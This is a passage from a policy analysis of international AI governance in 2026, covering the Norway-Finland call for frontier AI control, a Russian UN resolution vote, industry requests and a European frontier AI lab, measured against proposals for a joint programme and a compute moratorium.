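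There is a reasonable case that China would accept a joint programme before the United States did. It would get votes and access to work that American companies now keep secret, and it would no longer risk losing the AI race. But Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said in New York on 25 September that China had missed the industrial revolution, suffered a century of humiliation for it, and had no intention of missing this one (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). A government that thinks this way might join a programme that guaranteed it a leading role, but would probably not accept a long halt while it was behind.

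Russia has also campaigned at the UN against the concentration of AI in a few hands, but its position on military AI conflicts with a moratorium. Its UN ambassador has said that Russia sees no reason for further restrictions on military AI, according to 72news.ru. The same outlet reports that UN talks on regulating AI weapons were postponed in November 2026 until 2028. Ministers and UN officials had asked in September for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin that November. If states can't yet start negotiating about one class of weapon, they are unlikely to open every military data centre to inspectors soon.

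### The governments that want oversight

Norway's prime minister and Finland's president launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026. It comes from the largest group of governments to ask for international control so far. The version Finland's president published has 22 signatures, two of them Finnish and one from the president of the European Commission, so it represents 20 countries and the EU. Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries a day later in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

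The signatories make three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before they release a model and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give all regions access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

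The text is more cautious than Garekar's description of it as a call for binding government oversight. It calls for mandatory testing, but it only calls on UN members to "explore" the idea of the institution. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the text creates no agency, sets no thresholds and binds nobody.

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Like the agency, which inspects nuclear plants but doesn't own them, Støre's institution would only check other people's AI. It could discover that a company had trained a dangerous model and call governments to a meeting, but nothing in the text would let it take over the company's work or forbid the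 next training run.

The countries that did not sign matter more than the number of signatures. Stanciuc names the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as absent. The United States and China hold about nine tenths of the computing power of the top AI supercomputers, so the signatories together have at most about a tenth. The Dutch and German parts of the chip supply chain give the signatories some leverage, but the September text contains no proposal to use it.

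Singapore went a little further on 26 September, when Balakrishnan told the General Assembly that states should explore all options, including "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards", Garekar reports. He wanted rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they go wrong. He also thought AI might need an institution to set common technical standards, and gave the atomic agency and the International Telecommunication Union as examples. He said any lasting arrangement must give all states a meaningful stake, including those without advanced models or much money.

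He did not want a moratorium, saying it was too late to call for a halt because of the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies that already have leading models. The MAGIC proposal suggested Singapore as a neutral home for its laboratory, but the laboratory depends on a ban that Singapore's government thinks is out of reach. A framework convention could in principle add a protocol on joint development later, as CIGI's would, but Singapore has not asked for one.

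Other leaders made similar but vaguer requests in the same week. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, asked for a common international legal framework. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency, according to Stanciuc. Emmanuel Macron pressed for stronger controls, although France had not signed the September call.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call on the day of its launch and repeated its request for an institution to set standards and enable verification. A few days earlier he had listed "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats and warned against a race to the bottom on safety (Asianet Newsable, 2026, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*). In his farewell address on 22 September he asked for "responsible pacing" of AI, which could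 mean slower development, but he did not ask governments to pool their AI development.

### The vote on Russia's draft

On 24 November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance. The resolution, which excluded military uses, affirmed the UN's role in discussions of AI, supported the UN's scientific panel and policy dialogue, and called for respect for human rights. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said it also stressed the need to prevent a handful of companies and states from monopolising AI, and to widen developing countries' access to the technology (Vedomosti, 2026, *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией*).

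The draft passed by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes reports 47 abstentions, and the Russian outlets report 42. The EconoTimes count is probably more reliable because it cites the UN's own press release. EconoTimes dates both the release and the vote to 25 November. The abstentions don't change the result, because a committee needs only a majority of the states that vote yes or no.

| Vote | States that news reports name | Reasons and reservations |
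|---|---|---|
| For (79) | Russia, China, India, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Qatar, Mexico | Russia said the text created no duplicate processes. Mexico wanted respect for the existing mandates of the panel and the dialogue. |
| Against (57) | United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Norway, Switzerland, Paraguay | The United States said the text favoured some technologies and approaches over others. Britain said it lacked consensus. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, had mainly procedural objections. |
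| Abstained (42 or 47) | Zambia | Poorer countries had no secure funding to take a meaningful part in the second dialogue. |

Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun.

Norway, Canada and Australia all voted against the Russian text, although Norway had launched the September call two months earlier and the other two had signed it. They could want an institution to inspect AI and still object to this draft or to the way Russia had introduced it.

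It is less clear how much the split was about sharing benefits. CNews claims that Western governments particularly resisted the passages on exchanging technology and helping development, and Chumakov dismissed their stated reasons as tricks to delay important decisions. This is the sponsor's account of its opponents, whose objections in the EconoTimes report are mostly about procedure. The American objection is the exception, and it would apply far more strongly to a treaty for a single programme, because such a treaty would reserve advanced AI for one developer.

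Earlier decisions suggest that helping poorer countries did not by itself divide the Assembly. China's 2024 resolution was about such help and passed without a vote. Both sides also sounded pleased with the August 2025 consensus on the panel and the dialogue. The European Union said the outcome sent "a strong signal to the world" that the UN was still relevant, the United Nations reported at the time. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, also supported the outcome, but warned that the group's flexibility did not mean it had given up its priorities, above all help with building capacity and real participation.

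Distrust of the sponsors probably explains part of the change. Russia's co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, which would make many Western governments suspicious of almost any text. The United States can oppose a resolution because of the countries associated with it. At the same meeting it voted against a draft on sand and dust storms, which 179 states supported, because the text mentioned meetings in Tehran. However, the American government has also changed since 2024, and the Russian draft differed from the Chinese one, so it is impossible to tell from the vote how much each of these factors mattered.

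Zambia's abstention may be the most useful one for anyone drafting a treaty. Zambia complained that developing countries could not count on having the money to attend the discussion where they were supposed to have a say. A treaty that promises poor countries a share of future AI profits but does not pay for their delegates and experts would invite the same reaction.

The draft resolution received only 58 per cent of the yes and no votes, even though it was non-binding and did not ask anyone to give up a laboratory. A treaty conference would normally need two thirds. The full Assembly is due to vote on the draft in December.

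A cross-regional group would probably be a more successful sponsor. The September signatories include Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates as well as European governments, so neither bloc could easily dismiss their proposal as the other side's.

### What companies and the public have asked for

On 23 September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, Aguirre reports. These requests are consistent with both genuine alarm and the companies' commercial interests. Common standards would also bind a careful company's rivals, and none of the three requests would require the companies to hand over their models or customers to an international body.

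An earlier appeal with more specific aims came in September 2025, when more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, former heads of state and senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026 (MLex, 2025, *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates*). A red line forbids a particular use or behaviour, and can restrain every developer without merging any of them. With less than a month left, governments have not reached such an agreement.

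Even the Future of Life Institute, which published Christoph's design for IAIGO, did not call for a joint programme in response to the September speeches. Its president, Aguirre, asked every country to license AI companies, make them and their executives liable for serious harm, and ban companies from its market if they can't meet basic safety requirements. He also called for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, particularly AI that improves itself. The last demand overlaps with the moratorium, but governments could enforce all four through national law.

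Polls show wide public support for rules on AI. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, found that roughly three quarters thought AI needed international regulation. In an American poll for the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, 64 per cent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be developed.

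Supporters of the treaty could cite both results, but so could people who want licensed companies or a permanent ban. Wanting proof of safety first does not imply a view on who should own the AI afterwards. A more useful poll would describe what countries would have to give up. It could ask Americans whether they would close their country's leading AI projects if China did the same, and whether they would accept a programme in which other countries could outvote the United States. Support might well be much lower in such a poll.

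### What governments are building instead

European governments have begun to pool their resources, but they are doing so to compete. On 2 September 2026 France and the Netherlands said they wanted to "double down" on European action to develop frontier models and secure access to them (Government of the Netherlands, 2026, *franco dutch tech dialogue europe will bridge the tech gap*). On 2 December they launched the European Future AI Initiative in Paris with Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland, and with the European Commission's support. Its laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027.

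The first phase is supposed to bring together more than €1 billion in resources, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. The founding partners include the American chip designer AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group. The seven governments are considering adding 100 million hours of processor time a year on public machines for five years.

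The governments plan to form a consortium that would pool the computing time and own the laboratory, a non-profit company. The laboratory would hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time between them. Its research would extend beyond today's chatbots to models of the physical world, new training methods, simulation and tools for scientific research. Other states could join the consortium later.

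This lab is the nearest thing to a "CERN for AI" that governments have agreed to so far. Like CERN in physics, it pays for work that is too expensive for a university team and too far from the market for most investors. But it has no exclusive rights, and its purpose is almost the opposite of a world programme's. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes it as part of an effort to rely less on American and Chinese providers. Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, said that the next breakthroughs in AI must be both made and used in Europe (Super Express, *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*). European governments have an obvious reason to want that, since they lost access to two American models in June.

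Finland, Germany and the Netherlands belong to the laboratory and also signed the September call. A government can want both inspectors for everyone's AI and an AI industry of its own, so the three countries' signatures are poor evidence that they would give up their own industries to get a joint programme.

The laboratory is small beside the leading companies, but a strict moratorium would still affect it. A hundred million processor hours would keep about 11,400 chips busy for a year. If they were as fast as Nvidia's H100 and ran at 40 per cent of top speed, a common figure for large training runs, they would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. The laboratory will divide this time among many projects, and the machines may not be in one place, but a single project with 1 per cent of the year's allowance could exceed MAGIC's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Under Forethought's limit of 10²⁷, the laboratory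 could legally use all five years' allowance to train one model.

The consortium's commitment to open science would cause a second conflict. Its founders have not yet decided on the licences for its results and models. If it publishes more efficient training methods, it will reveal the kind of knowledge that a future programme would have to keep secret. The seven governments could avoid the problem by offering their consortium to the programme as a founding member's contribution. That would be easier before 2027, while the laboratory has no staff, than after researchers and companies depend on it.
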